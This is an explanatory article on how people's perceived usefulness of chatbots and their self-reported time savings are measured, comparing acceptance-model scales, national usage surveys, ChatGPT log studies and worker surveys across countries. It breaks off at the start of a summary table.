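# How useful people find language model assistants and how much time they say they save, by task, domain and user

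## What do "useful" and "time saved" mean, and how are they measured?

A language model assistant is a program that answers typed or spoken requests with text from a large language model. The model has been trained on an enormous amount of writing to predict how a passage continues. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are examples, and survey designers often call them chatbots. Most users have no technical background in AI. At work or at home, they ask for things like a draft of an email, a letter in another language, an explanation of a medical bill or advice about a difficult neighbour.

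Much of what researchers know about how these ordinary users benefit comes from asking them. Some researchers measure perceived usefulness, which is how much a person believes a tool helps them get things done, by asking people to agree or disagree with set statements. Others ask people how many hours they save, which gives a reported time saving. The two answers need not go together. For example, an assistant that makes a complaint letter less unpleasant to write may be useful to someone who still spends just as long on it.

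### Perceived usefulness

The usual questionnaire for measuring usefulness is much older than chatbots. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *A Technology Acceptance Model for Empirically Testing New End-User Information Systems*, Davis (1985) proposed a model of why people accept or reject computer systems at work. In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis (1989) provided tested scales for the model's two central beliefs. Perceived usefulness is the degree to which a person believes that a particular system would improve their job performance, and perceived ease of use is the degree to which they believe that using it would take no effort.

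*User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues, 2003) reprints in full the six statements for each belief. For usefulness, respondents judge whether the system would speed up their tasks, improve their performance, increase their productivity, enhance their effectiveness, make their job easier, and be useful in their job overall. Only the first statement mentions speed outright, so a high score doesn't prove that anyone saved time. The ease-of-use statements cover whether the tool would be easy to learn, flexible, clear to interact with, and so on, so a chatbot could score high on them without being any help with a task such as a tax return.

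Davis tested the scales on 152 users of four programs. The answers within each scale were very consistent, with reliabilities of 0.98 for usefulness and 0.94 for ease of use, where 1 is the maximum. Usefulness correlated with how much people said they used a program (0.63) and how much they predicted they would use it (0.85). Ease of use correlated less with both (0.45 and 0.59), and Davis's regressions suggested that it affects use mainly by making a program seem more useful. But each correlation compares two self-reports from the same person, which tends to inflate it.

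In the model, perceived usefulness also leads to an intention to use the system, and that intention leads to actual use. Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw (1989), in *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, found that after 14 weeks perceived usefulness explained more than half of the variance in people's intentions. The correlation between intention and use was 0.63. Ease of use had a small effect, which faded over the period.

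By 2003 there were eight rival models of this sort. Venkatesh and colleagues compared them using data from four organisations, where they questioned the same employees three times in six months, and then merged them into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, or UTAUT. UTAUT's counterpart to perceived usefulness is performance expectancy, the degree to which someone believes that using the system will help them make gains in job performance. This is a broad concept that combines Davis's scale with four similar measures from other models. One set of statements compares the system with whatever people used before it. Another includes the expectation that coworkers will think the user competent and that a raise will become more likely.

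In every older model that included such a belief, it was the strongest predictor of intention at all three measurements, whether or not the employer required people to use the system. Beliefs about effort mattered only immediately after training. UTAUT explained 69% of the variance in intention, compared with 17% to 53% for the older models, and 70% in two further organisations. Intention was less closely linked to actual use. In the same data, intention and people's sense of control over using the system together explained 35% to 39% of the variance in use.

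All of this research predicts whether people will take up a tool, without testing whether they are right to think it helps them.

### What students mean by a useful chatbot

Pitts and Motamedi (2026), in *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?*, applied Davis's model to language model assistants. They surveyed undergraduates at a large public research university and kept 229 complete responses out of 293. Nearly two thirds of the students used chatbots daily or weekly. Each student rated 24 statements from 1 to 5, with four statements for each of six concepts: intention to use a chatbot for learning, usefulness, ease of use, trust, enjoyment, and social norms (whether people who matter to the student would approve).

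The analysis used partial least squares structural equation modelling, which combines the four answers on each concept into a score and then estimates how the scores depend on one another. The table gives the coefficients. The first means that, among students with the same scores on the other beliefs, those who scored one standard deviation higher on usefulness scored 0.385 standard deviations higher on intention.

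| Belief | Link to intention | Link to perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | 0.385 | – |
| Enjoyment | 0.247 | 0.197 |
| Ease of use | 0.142 (not significant) | 0.301 |
| Social norms | 0.093 (not significant) | 0.121 |
| Trust | 0.077 (not significant) | 0.428 |

The five beliefs together explained 70.2% of the variance in intention, but usefulness added little of its own to the prediction once the other four were in the model. Those four (trust, ease of use, enjoyment and social norms) explained 80.5% of the variance in usefulness itself. Answers about trust and usefulness were so closely related that the pair failed a common check on whether two sets of questions measure different things (a ratio of 0.904, where 0.90 is the usual limit). A student who calls a chatbot useful may largely be reporting that it seems dependable and pleasant. Because the students answered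 everything in one sitting, the coefficients describe associations, and the direction of each link is an assumption of the model.

Pitts and Motamedi raise a second difficulty, which is that students mean different things by "useful". Some want a chatbot to explain the material, give feedback or support their reasoning so that they understand more, while others want it to produce answers so that they have less work to do. Both groups could agree with the four survey statements, which are that a chatbot would be a useful tool while learning, reduce frustration, provide valuable support, and be of use. A student who wants to follow a proof and one who just wants to finish the problem set can both tick 5. The study did not measure learning, so it provides no evidence of which group gained.

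### The counterfactual question

Time saved is the difference between how long something took and how long it would have taken without AI. The second time can't be observed directly, so survey researchers ask people to estimate it. The best-known version of the question comes from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, and the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) gives its wording. The survey reminds respondents how many hours they said they worked last week, then asks how many additional hours they would have needed to complete the same amount of work if they had had no access to generative AI that week.

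The share of work hours saved is the number of extra hours a person says they would have needed without the assistant, divided by the hours they worked. For someone who worked 38 hours and would have needed 2 more, the share is 2/38, or 5.3%. Because the divisor is the hours actually worked, not the 40 hours the job would have taken, 5.3% is also the rise in output per hour, since the person did 40 hours' worth of work in 38.

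The result then depends on whose hours go into the denominator. Suppose this person is one of ten colleagues who each work 38 hours a week. Four of them use an assistant, and each of the four spends 6 hours a week working with it and saves 2 hours. The other six do not use one.

| Hours saved, divided by | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked by the users | 8/152 | 5.3% |
| Hours worked by all ten colleagues | 8/380 | 2.1% |
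| Hours the users spent with the assistant | 8/24 | 33% |

All three percentages describe the same eight hours, and published figures also differ because they use different denominators. In its first results from November 2024, which the researchers have since revised, the St. Louis Fed reported savings of 5.4% among users and 1.4% across all workers. The official series now uses all workers and counts non-users as zero, as Bick, Blandin and Deming explain in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. In the appendix to their main paper, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, they also calculate the gain per hour of use. They weight hours by wages and divide a saving of 2.1% by the 7.0% of work hours that people spent using the technology, which gives 30%.

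The St. Louis Fed figure for users can also mislead, though less seriously, because it averages each person's percentage and so counts part-time and full-time workers equally. If one person saves 2 hours in a 10-hour week and another saves 2 hours in a 40-hour week, their percentages average 12.5%, but together they save 8% of the hours they work.

The question also limits what people can report. Its answers range from less than one additional hour to more than four, so someone for whom the assistant saved no time, or who lost time correcting it, has no accurate answer to pick. A similar US Census Bureau question in March 2026 allowed for both cases. The Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 10% of those who had used AI at work in the past week said it saved no time and 3% said the work took longer. The phrase "the same amount of work" also leaves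 out benefits such as a report that a person would never have written without help, or one that came out better in the same number of hours. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which presents the series to a general audience, calls self-reported savings "inherently approximate".

### Who answers, and about what

The Census Bureau survey uses a probability sample, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. According to The Census Project's *FRN on Household Pulse Survey* (2026), the Bureau recruits households from its Master Address File, a list of the country's addresses. People can decline to take part, but they cannot volunteer.

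Bick and his coauthors instead use an opt-in panel of about 15 million people run by the survey company Qualtrics. They acknowledge in their appendix that the panel is not a random sample of the population. To compensate, Qualtrics fills quotas by sex, age, education, income and other traits, and the economists then weight the answers until the sample matches the government's monthly labour survey on those traits and on occupation. The weighted sample also closely matches that survey on some traits they did not target, such as weekly earnings. Weighting cannot correct for differences that nobody recorded. People who sign up to answer online surveys may well be more comfortable with new software than others of the same age and occupation, and if so the panel overstates how many workers use AI.

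The order of the questions also affects the results. Until August 2025, the survey first asked whether people had heard of generative AI, and only those who said yes were asked about use. That month, the researchers randomly gave some respondents a version that asked about use first. In that group, 88.4% said they had heard of generative AI, compared with 79.6% under the old order. The researchers suggest that some people may have answered "no" under the old order because they guessed it would spare them further questions. Correcting for the difference raised the 2024 estimates of use by five to six percentage points, which also raised the estimated time savings averaged over all workers.

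The surveys also asked about slightly different things. Bick and his coauthors described generative AI to respondents as AI that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts. Their examples included ChatGPT, Gemini and the image generator Midjourney, according to the NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI*. The Census Bureau's description was much broader and included machine learning and voice recognition. Respondents to both surveys probably had mostly language model assistants in mind, but neither survey asked about them separately.

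### Other instruments

Besides agreement scales and hour counts, some studies use mental effort ratings, in which people score how demanding a task felt. Researchers often collect these with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well the person thinks they did. Such ratings can show that work felt easier with an assistant, but not that it was done faster or that the result was better.

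In-chat ratings, given with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath a reply, record the immediate reactions of users who choose to click, often before they know whether the answer was right.

Usage logs, the providers' records of conversations, show what people asked for and how often, but not how long the same work would have taken without the assistant. Sorting the conversations by type of work is also error-prone. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) find that measures built on chat logs tend to put too many conversations into generic activities that span many occupations.

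In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an assistant and time both groups. The difference between the groups is a measured time saving, so it doesn't depend on people imagining how long their work would have taken without the assistant. But it may not hold for other tasks, people or versions of the assistant, and a newer version may be on sale by the time the results appear.

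## What do people use assistants for, and how many find them helpful?

### How many people use them

About half of US adults (49%) say they use a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, and about a quarter of all adults use one daily, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 from a standing panel that it recruits by random sampling. Among chatbot users, a third use one several times a day or more, and 31% use one less often than several times a week (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026).

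Many other people read the output of language models without opening a chatbot. Six in ten adults told Pew that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% were not sure. Even if every chatbot user reads these summaries, at least 11% of adults read them but do not use a chatbot. Pew's published questions cover whether people read the summaries, but not whether they find them useful.

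Surveys of volunteers can overstate how many people use chatbots. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies. They found that 92.7% had used a chatbot and about 68% used one every week. A survey by the BBC and the polling company Ipsos, which they cite, put the figures for 2026 at 58% and 35%. The Prolific sample matched the UK population on age, gender and region, but 59% had a university degree and 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good. Enock and Margetts accept that their overall rates of use are probably too high for the country as a whole, and they present the survey as evidence of what chatbot users do with the technology.

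### What they use them for

Looking things up is the most common purpose in the United States. The table gives the share of people who told Pew that they ever use a chatbot for each of nine purposes.

| Purpose | Chatbot users | All adults |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 86% | 42% |
| Tasks at work (employed people only) | 63% | 38% |
| Fun or entertainment | 51% | 25% |
| Creating or editing images or videos | 48% | 24% |
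| Medical advice | 42% | 20% |
| Diet and fitness information | 40% | 20% |
| News | 27% | 13% |
| Emotional support or advice | 20% | 10% |
| Companionship | 8% | 4% |

The list has no entry for writing or translation. Someone who uses ChatGPT to word a complaint to a landlord would have trouble choosing an entry, so the survey cannot measure how common that kind of help is outside work.

Enock and Margetts asked their weekly users about five broader purposes. Practical tasks were the most common, with 64% using chatbots for them very often and another 27% occasionally. This category includes generating text, coding, other work tasks and factual searches. 36% used chatbots very often, and 39% occasionally, for planning and collaboration, such as planning meals, brainstorming or asking for travel tips. Fewer used them at least occasionally for personal and emotional support (31%), deep conversations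 (25%) or role-play (14%). The 31% is not directly comparable with Pew's 20%, because the British question also covered help with important decisions and the figure excludes people who use chatbots less than once a week.

Surveys like these give someone who asked a chatbot about a rash once last year the same weight as someone who asks about their health every morning. Conversation logs give heavy users more weight because they count messages. The working paper *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is a large study of such logs by OpenAI's economic research team and David Deming, the Harvard economist who also co-wrote the surveys of hours saved. It covers messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans and excludes accounts that companies buy for their staff. According to a summary of the study titled *What ChatGPT Users Want*, the sample consisted of 1.58 million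 messages from more than 1.1 million conversations.

A language model classified these messages, and no person read them. The model was given each message with up to ten earlier ones from the same conversation, and assigned it to one of 24 topics, which the researchers grouped into broader categories. It also labelled each message as work or non-work, and sorted messages by what the user wanted: "asking" (seeking information or advice), "doing" (having ChatGPT produce something, such as a draft or a table) or "expressing" (sharing thoughts or feelings without wanting information, advice or output).

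Three topics made up nearly 80% of conversations. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview* (2025), which summarises the study, gives the shares:

- Practical guidance was about 29%. This is advice that ChatGPT fits to the user, such as tutoring, a workout plan or ideas for a project.
- Seeking information was about 24%. It includes facts, products, current events and recipes, and is the closest substitute for a web search.
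- Writing was about 24%. It includes drafting, editing, summarising and translating, and in about two thirds of these messages users wanted changes to text they had supplied.

Computer programming accounted for only about 4% of messages. Personal topics were also a small share, which is compatible with the survey results because the fifth of users who turn to a chatbot for emotional support may do so only occasionally.

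OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classifies 49% of messages as asking, 40% as doing and 11% as expressing. Among work messages, doing was the largest category, at 56%. Time savings are easier to estimate for doing than for asking. Someone who had ChatGPT draft a report can at least guess how long it would have taken to write alone, but someone who asked whether to repair or replace an old boiler has no obvious number of hours to report, even if the advice was valuable.

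Non-work messages rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Work use also grew, but more slowly. The main surveys of time savings cover paid work, so they leave out most of what people do with ChatGPT on these plans.

The labels are rough. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critique of the method, points out that the researchers checked their classifiers against only 149 conversations. Human raters agreed only moderately on topics, with a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The critic also ran some examples through the published instructions. A question about how to make an email look more professional was classified as "asking", although the user may well want a better email. Large differences between topics are probably real despite such errors, but the split between asking and doing is less reliable.

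### What has changed since

OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* describes Signals, a data platform where the company now publishes regular updates on consumer use. Practical guidance was the most common use in the October 2026 figures, at 28.1% of requests, according to Rijo (2026) in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. Coding help had fallen to 4.6%. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that about one message in five was for looking things up, roughly the same share as writing.

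Over the same period, work fell from 51.6% of requests to 32.2% (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). Trends within this series or the earlier study's are safer to rely on than comparisons between the two. They already disagree about the summer of 2024, when the earlier study put work at about 47%, and Southern notes that information seeking rose less in the new data than in the old. The difference between the earlier study's 27% for June 2025 and the new 32.2% therefore doesn't show that work use recovered.

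Writing now makes up a lower share of ChatGPT messages, but the total number of messages has grown so much that people may not be writing less with it. Some work may also have moved elsewhere. OpenAI warns that the data probably understate business and technical use because they exclude business accounts and its coding tool, Codex.

Health comes first when conversations are sorted by subject instead of by the kind of help a person wants, as in OpenAI's categories. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* sorted 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations, shared by an opt-in panel of Americans between July 2025 and June 2026, into 28 subjects. One in ten conversations was about health, putting it ahead of work and making images. A request to shorten a letter to a health insurer could count as health under this scheme and as writing under OpenAI's. The share of conversations about health peaked at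 about one in eight at around 5 and 6 in the morning. Few people can ring a doctor's surgery at that hour, so part of the appeal may be that the assistant is available.

### How many people say they help

Pew asked chatbot users whether using chatbots helps or hurts five aspects of their lives. The "helps" column includes people who said it helps a little or a lot.

| Aspect | Helps | Of which, helps a lot | Neither | Hurts |
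|---|---|---|---|---|
| How productive you are | 61% | 21% | 29% | 9% |
| How informed you are | 58% | 17% | 32% | 10% |
| How creative you are | 43% | 12% | 35% | 22% |
| How happy you are | 16% | 4% | 74% | 9% |
| Your relationships with other people | 13% | 3% | 72% | 15% |

Most users believe that chatbots make them more productive and better informed, but most of these users say the help is small. Users are more divided on creativity, and about one in five report that chatbots harm it. Relationships are the only item on which more people reported harm than help, and the difference is slight.

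The main report presents these results differently. Gottfried and colleagues write that three in ten US adults say chatbots help their productivity, which is correct but easy to misread. The percentage is of all adults, and about half of them never got the question because they do not use chatbots. Out of every 100 adults, the answers work out roughly as follows:

- 51 do not use chatbots
- 30 use them and say they help their productivity
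- 14 use them and say they make no difference
- 5 use them and say they hurt it

Of the 49 in every 100 people who have used chatbots, 30 found them helpful, or 61% of users. About 19 in 100 people have used chatbots and said they were no help, fewer than the 70 in 100 one might infer from the fact that 30% of all people found them helpful. The 61% describes current users and may not hold if everyone used chatbots.

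The 61% figure also doesn't show how people benefit. "Productive" might mean finishing sooner, getting more done or finally starting something they had put off. The figure also depends on who answers. Only 13% of AI users in the Census Bureau's workplace survey reported saving no time or losing some, whereas 38% of users in Pew's survey reported no gain in productivity or a loss. Pew's users include retirees, others without paid work and people who rarely open a chatbot, all of whom have less opportunity to become more productive with one. The surveys also asked different questions, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that one of them is wrong.

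People can also find a chatbot helpful without enjoying it. Only 36% of users told Pew that they enjoy using chatbots a great deal or a fair amount, and 25% said not too much or not at all. Among the students Pitts and Motamedi surveyed, enjoyment was correlated with perceived usefulness. The national figures are consistent with that link, but many people evidently use chatbots for the results rather than for enjoyment.

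The British survey is less direct. Enock and Margetts found that 77% of their sample felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70% felt worried about the risks, so many people must have felt both. On a scale from 0 (more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms), the average answer was 56.7. Weekly users scored nearly 19 points higher than other people of similar age, gender, education and politics. These questions concern what chatbots may do in general, so the answers don't show whether chatbots saved respondents any time.

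The same survey asked about trust, which matters because checking an answer you distrust takes time. Each respondent rated six sources of information on two of six topics. The share who trusted chatbots at least somewhat was 71% for public services, 70% for climate change, 69% for legal matters, 67% for health and 63% for elections, but only 38% for personal relationships. Far fewer trusted them very much, such as 18% on health. On most topics, people trusted chatbots less than experts, online search, or friends and family, but more than social media or newspapers and television.

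The odds of trusting chatbots were 3.3 to 4.5 times as high among weekly users as among other respondents, depending on the topic. Good experiences may build trust, or people who already trust chatbots may be more likely to use them weekly. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Satisfaction in the chat logs

Chatterji and colleagues also tried to measure satisfaction without asking users. According to Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*, they used a language model to label exchanges good, bad or unknown based on the user's next message. Thanks would suggest a good exchange, for example, and a complaint about a mistake a bad one.

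By mid-2025, good exchanges outnumbered bad ones by more than four to one, excluding those of unknown quality, according to eDiscovery Today. The ratio was highest for self-expression, at about seven to one, and lowest for technical help and for multimedia, which includes making images, at about two to one. It was also higher when people asked for information or advice than when they asked the assistant to do a task.

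This is weak evidence that ChatGPT is useful. When people tried the same labelling task, they agreed with one another little more often than chance would produce (Thoughtful Technologist reports a kappa of 0.13). If people cannot tell from a conversation whether the user was satisfied, it is hard to know what a model's label means. Even an accurate label would record only the user's immediate reaction, as a thumbs-up does. The ratio also does not compare using ChatGPT with what the person would otherwise have done, so a satisfied user might have found the same answer just as fast on a search engine.

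The method also needs a next message, and many conversations have none. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often this happens, using a public collection of conversations. Tutoring conversations averaged 3.13 turns, translation 1.35 and image creation 1.08. If a turn is one request and its answer, an average of 1.35 means that at least 65% of translation conversations ended after the first answer. Presumably some of those users were satisfied with the translation and others gave up. The satisfaction ratio includes neither group, so for short tasks it reflects only the minority of users who sent another message.

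Topics are also hard to compare because failure is easier to see in some than in others. Code that doesn't run produces an error message, and a picture of a hand with six fingers is plainly wrong, but there is no such test for a sympathetic reply to someone who has had a bad day. The gap between seven to one and two to one may therefore reflect how quickly users notice a fault as much as how much the assistant helped them. The figures are also from 2025, and image and coding tools have improved a lot since then.

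### Why half of adults do not use them

Pew Research Center's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026) covers the 51% of US adults who never use chatbots. Respondents rated five possible reasons and could choose more than one.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested in using them | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 24% |
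| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% |

Non-users named lack of interest as a major reason twice as often as not knowing how to use a chatbot. Lessons might help those who don't know how, but would do little for people who see no need for a chatbot or don't want to give a company their medical history. Two thirds of non-users said they were unlikely to start in the next 12 months, and 5% said they were very or extremely likely to.

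Most of the figures on helpfulness, and many of those on time saved, come from studies made up only of users. These are people who expected enough benefit to start and then found enough to continue, which affects how to read the results. Pew's change of wording makes this selection stronger. In 2024 Pew asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, but in 2026 it asked whether they ever use one, so a person who tried ChatGPT twice and gave up should now answer no. The 61% therefore excludes disappointed former users, and the published questions do not distinguish them from people who have never tried a chatbot.

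A chatbot could still be useful to someone who has no interest in one. A person who has never tried one may not know that it could explain a pension letter or translate a message from a grandchild's school. But non-users differ from users in ways that probably affect how much they would benefit. They are older on average, and retired people have no working hours to save. People who distrust the answers would have to spend time checking them. Chatbots could make about 30% of adults more productive if none of the non-users would gain, and 61% if non-users gained as often as current users do, but non-users' reasons for staying away make the higher figure hard to assume.

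## How much time do users say they save?

In national surveys, people who use language model assistants at work typically report saving about two or three hours a week. In the United States, the average saving across all workers, including those who never use an assistant, is about 2% of working time. Companies that sell AI have published figures that look much larger, such as OpenAI's 40 to 60 minutes a day, but much of the gap disappears when the figures are converted to the same units.

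### The US quarterly series

Bick, Blandin and Deming ask their question about extra hours in the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64. When they first asked it, in November 2024, users reported saving an average of 5.4% of their work hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. According to the St. Louis Fed, 33.0% of users said they saved an hour or less, 26.4% two hours, 20.1% three hours and 20.5% four hours or more. Frequent users reported larger savings. A third of daily users said they saved at least four hours, compared with 11.5% of those who used AI on only one day.

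The official series for all workers has since risen by about half. Bick and colleagues estimate savings at 1.4% of all work hours in the last quarter of 2024, 2.0% a year later and 2.2% in each of the first two quarters of 2026. The FRED Blog gives 1.6% as the starting point, but in the data 1.6% is the figure for the first quarter of 2025.

The series has no separate figure for users, but a rough one is easy to work out. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of workers had used generative AI for their job in the past week. If they worked the same average hours as everyone else, their saving was:

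2.2% ÷ 39.2% = 5.6%

This is again about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week.

The correct divisor is 39.2%, the share of workers who used AI for work in the past week, because only they are asked about time saved. In the same survey, 45.2% of workers said they use generative AI for their job at all (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). Dividing by 45.2% would give 4.9%, because it would spread the savings over people who did not use AI for work that week.

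The 5.6% estimate for 2026 also assumes that users and non-users work equal hours. If users worked 42 hours a week and non-users 38, users would account for 41.6% of all hours, and their saving would be 5.3%. We can check the method against the first results, from 2024, because they include both the total saving and a direct average for users. Bick and colleagues found that 23% of workers had used AI in the past week. Dividing the total saving of 1.4% by that share gives 6.1%, but the direct average was 5.4%. The 2026 estimate could easily be wrong by half a percentage point or more.

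Even so, the average user does not seem to save much more time than in 2024. The national total has risen mainly because more people use AI. In the third quarter of 2024, 28.2% of workers had used it in the past week. The small change per user is a little surprising, since the models improved enormously over the same period. Perhaps better models make little difference to a routine email. But the survey would also miss some of the growth, because its highest answer is "more than 4 hours". Someone whose saving rose from 5 hours to 15 would give the same answer both times.

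### The Census Bureau's survey

In a separate survey from March 2026, the US Census Bureau found that 55% of workers had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks, and that 70% of this group had used it in the past week. Multiplying the two gives 38.5% of all workers, close to the 39.2% in the Real-Time Population Survey, although the Bureau described AI more broadly.

The table gives the full distribution of answers. The right-hand column multiplies each share by 38.5%.

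| Time saved in the past week | Workers who used AI that week | All workers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 4 hours | 15% | 6% |
| 3 to 4 hours | 15% | 6% |
| 1 to 2 hours | 31% | 12% |
| Less than 1 hour | 25% | 10% |
| None | 10% | 4% |
| Work took longer | 3% | 1% |

Just under a quarter of all workers, then, said that AI had saved them at least an hour that week.

As a rough estimate, the average user saved 1.8 hours. This assumes that "less than 1 hour" means 0.5 hours, "1 to 2 hours" means 1.5, "3 to 4 hours" means 3.5 and "more than 4 hours" means 5, and that people whose work took longer lost an hour each. If everyone works 40 hours, the time saved is 4.6% of users' hours and 1.8% of everyone's hours.

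The guess about the top group is the weakest of these. If its members saved ten hours each instead of five, the average would rise to 2.6 hours, or 6.5% of users' hours and 2.5% of all hours. Such large savings may not be rare. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, found that 9% of US workers report saving eight hours or more a week. The Census Bureau found a smaller share saving more than four hours.

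The Real-Time Population Survey's estimate of time savings, 2.2% of all hours, falls between 1.8% and 2.5%. The two surveys recruited people in different ways, so the similar results are a good sign that the national figure does not depend on the opt-in panel. People could still be misjudging how much time they save, since both surveys rely on the same kind of guess.

### Europe and Korea

For *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers in seven countries the American survey question: the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands. They surveyed about 5,000 people per country through a commercial online panel in May and June 2025, and about 3,000 more in January and February 2026. They weighted the answers to match each country's workforce.

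US users reported saving an average of 6.1% of their work hours. Since 37.1% of US workers had used AI in the previous week, this amounts to 2.3% of hours across all workers, close to the estimate from the quarterly series. The average across all workers in the six European countries was 1.4%, ranging from 1.0% in France to 1.8% in the United Kingdom. Most of the gap between the US and Europe is because a smaller share of Europeans use AI for work. European users reported saving nearly as much as US users, with an average of 4.8% even in the country with the smallest savings.

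The study converts answers into hours by counting "less than 1 hour" as zero and "more than 4 hours" as five, and describes the result as a lower bound. The method is cautious, but the result isn't strictly a lower bound, because someone who lost two hours correcting an assistant's mistakes also counts as zero. In the Census Bureau's survey only 3% of users lost time, so the effect on the average is probably small.

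Estimates of the time saved per hour of use are much less consistent. In the seven countries together, users spent 3.19 hours a week with AI and saved 1.92 hours, or 36 minutes for each hour of use. In the US quarterly series, people used AI in 6.3% of all work hours and saved 2.2%, or about 21 minutes for each hour of use. The difference may arise because time spent with an assistant is hard to measure, as people tend to open one for a minute or two between other things. For 2024, the St. Louis Fed could only estimate that AI assisted users during 6.0% to 24.9% of their working hours.

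The European Central Bank's survey of workers, presented in Sondermann's *AI adoption and the productivity promise* (2026), produced higher figures. Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) reports that the median user saves three hours a week, or 7.7% of median working time. The bank's researchers estimate that AI saves about 3.8% of hours across the whole economy. This equals 7.7% multiplied by the 48.8% of workers who use AI and save time with it, which treats each of them as saving the median amount. A small number of workers report very large savings, according to the bank's text as quoted in Human Progress' *AI use reaches a majority of workers in Europe*, so the mean saving is probably higher than the median and the total would be higher than 3.8%.

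The bank's 3.8% is nearly three times the 1.4% that Bick and colleagues found in their six European countries. The two surveys cover different countries and count different people. Bick and colleagues' users saved around 5% or 6% each, so the 1.4% total implies that roughly a quarter of workers had used AI in the past week. In the central bank's survey, 52% of workers use AI for their job, up from 41% a year earlier, though some of them do not use it every week. Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses* reports that 44% of employed respondents to the bank's Consumer Expectations Survey used AI at work at least weekly in August 2026. Asking how much time people usually save can include the many occasional users whom a question about last week leaves out.

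South Korean workers report smaller savings. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 of them in May and June 2025 with funding from the Bank of Korea. They asked each worker to choose their main tasks from a list suited to their occupation and say how AI had changed the weekly hours spent on each, rather than give one total. For example, a worker might answer that AI cut 30 minutes a day from report writing over five days. Workers could also say that a task now took longer.

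Workers who had used AI in the past week (37.4% of all workers) reported saving an average of 3.8% of their working time, or 1.4% when averaged across all workers. About half of the users reported little or no change. A small group reported cutting their hours by more than 20%, and a few reported spending more time than before.

Suh and Oh divided by hours of actual work, excluding breaks and idle time. This makes the percentage larger, so the denominator does not explain the low figure for users. Timing is an unlikely explanation too, because the first round of the seven-country survey took place in almost exactly the same weeks. Going through tasks one at a time may make people more careful, or it may miss small savings on tasks they did not list. Korean jobs may also offer less time to save.

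### Surveys by companies with something to sell

OpenAI surveyed 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Finds AI Saves Workers Nearly an Hour a Day on Average* (2025). In OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, said AI saved them 40 to 60 minutes "per active day". People in data science, engineering and communications reported saving 60 to 80 minutes.

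OpenAI's report puts the saving at 40 to 60 minutes per "active" day, which presumably means a day on which the person uses ChatGPT. Someone who uses it five days a week would save between 3.3 and 5 hours a week. In the European Central Bank's survey, however, the average user in each demographic group used AI on 2.5 to 2.9 days a week, which would save between 1.7 and 2.9 hours, about what the national surveys find. The summary at the front of OpenAI's report omits "active" and gives the saving "per day", so a reader could easily multiply it by five to get a weekly total.

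Occasional users may save less on each day of use than people who rely on ChatGPT all week, so this conversion probably does not close the whole gap. The choice of workers helps explain the rest. Everyone whose savings OpenAI reports has access to a paid assistant through an employer, and many work in the kinds of jobs where AI helps most. In the St. Louis Fed's 2024 data, savings ranged from 0.6% of hours in leisure, accommodation and other services to 2.6% in information services. OpenAI's average also excludes non-users, so it doesn't measure the saving across a national workforce.

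Other companies have surveyed even narrower groups:

- Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, commissioned a poll of 1,068 full-time US employees in computer-based jobs in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026) reports that 79% of them used AI at work. The poll's figures for hours gained cover only users who had already said that they saved time.
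- The Work AI Institute's *Work AI Index* (2026), which also draws on data from the workplace AI company Glean, covers 6,000 "digital workers", 87% of whom use AI.
- SmarterX, which sells training in AI, polled 71 professionals for *66% of Professionals Say AI Is Saving Them 4+ Hours Per Week*. A third of them said that they save more than 12 hours a week, which is at least 30% of a 40-hour week.

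SmarterX calls its poll informal. Only 71 people answered, so a third of respondents is about 24 people, and people who answer a poll from an AI training company are likely to be keen on AI already. The poll is therefore no evidence of how much time ordinary office workers save.

### The estimates side by side

An asterisk marks a figure calculated above from published ones.

| Survey | Who and when | What people estimated | Saving among users | Saving among all workers |
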